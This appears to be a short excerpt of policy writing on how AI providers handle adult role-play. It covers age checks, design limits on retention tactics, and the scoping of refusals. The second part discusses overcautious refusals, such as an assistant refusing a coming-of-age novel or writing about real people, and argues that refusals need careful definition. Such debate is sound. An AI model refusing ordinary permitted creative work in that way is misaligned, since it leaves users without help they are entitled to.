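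The age check applies to sexual scenes more than violent ones partly by convention, and a provider could reasonably add one for extreme gore or drop it for a single love scene. The strictest checks are easiest to justify for role-play, where a teenager admitted by mistake could be harmed most.

The limits for adult role-play should deal with how the product behaves. A provider can avoid making users feel guilty for leaving, drop the notifications that call them back, and offer a natural place to stop, all without refusing a scene.

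Providers need to define these refusals carefully. An assistant that treats every mention of a 17-year-old as sexual would refuse a coming-of-age novel, and one that refuses to name real people couldn't write about a president. The hardest case is a survivor of childhood sexual abuse who wants her novel to show the abuse as graphically as she remembers it. The reader's consent would be real, and the character may be the author herself. But a provider can't tell her request from one made by someone who wants the scene for its own sake, so it will refuse both, and she will have to write the scene without the assistant's help.
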